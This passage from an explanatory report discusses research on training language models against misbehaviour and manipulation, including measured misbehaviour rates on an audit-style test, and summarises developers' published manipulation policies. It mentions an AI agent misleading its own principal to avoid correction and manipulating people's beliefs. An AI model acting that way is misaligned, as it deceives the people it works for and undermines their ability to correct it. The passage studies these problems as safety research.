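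A dataset that looked much less like the test generalised better. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, so Claude had nothing to gain by misbehaving. The dataset matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it also produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in an older version of the audits. The quality of the reasoning again mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate of misbehaviour on the test was 19%.

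These experiments didn't measure belief shifts, and most of them trained the model to imitate examples, without a penalty. They still give a reason to doubt that a penalty works in other kinds of conversation when designers have tested it only on the kind used in training. A fairer test would train a model with a penalty in one setting, such as house sales, and then check how it reports bad news about its own work. The results also suggest that training a model on explanations of why misleading people is wrong might generalise better than scoring it for not misleading them. Nobody has shown this for manipulation. The prosecutors also broke rules they could recite, which shows that knowing a rule isn't enough when training rewards breaking it.

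### What developers publish

AI companies have published rules and tests on manipulation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company will not allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how models behave.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including one for harmful manipulation, which the company calls exploratory (Google DeepMind, 2026). This threshold is meant to identify models that somebody could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically, resulting in severe harm. The company has tested Gemini 3 Pro for it. Version 3.1 of the framework, released in April 2026, places manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and covers misalignment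 in a separate section. The threshold and OpenAI's commitment are therefore mainly about people using a model to manipulate others, rather than an agent misleading its own principal to avoid correction.

A developer's rules, thresholds and evaluations don't show whether it also penalises belief shifts during training. Google's human experiments measure belief change, but they would be hard to turn into a penalty. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* needed thousands of volunteers to compare a few versions of one model, whereas reinforcement learning needs a score for every conversation. Such a penalty would probably have to rely on simulated listeners or a model that predicts what people will believe.
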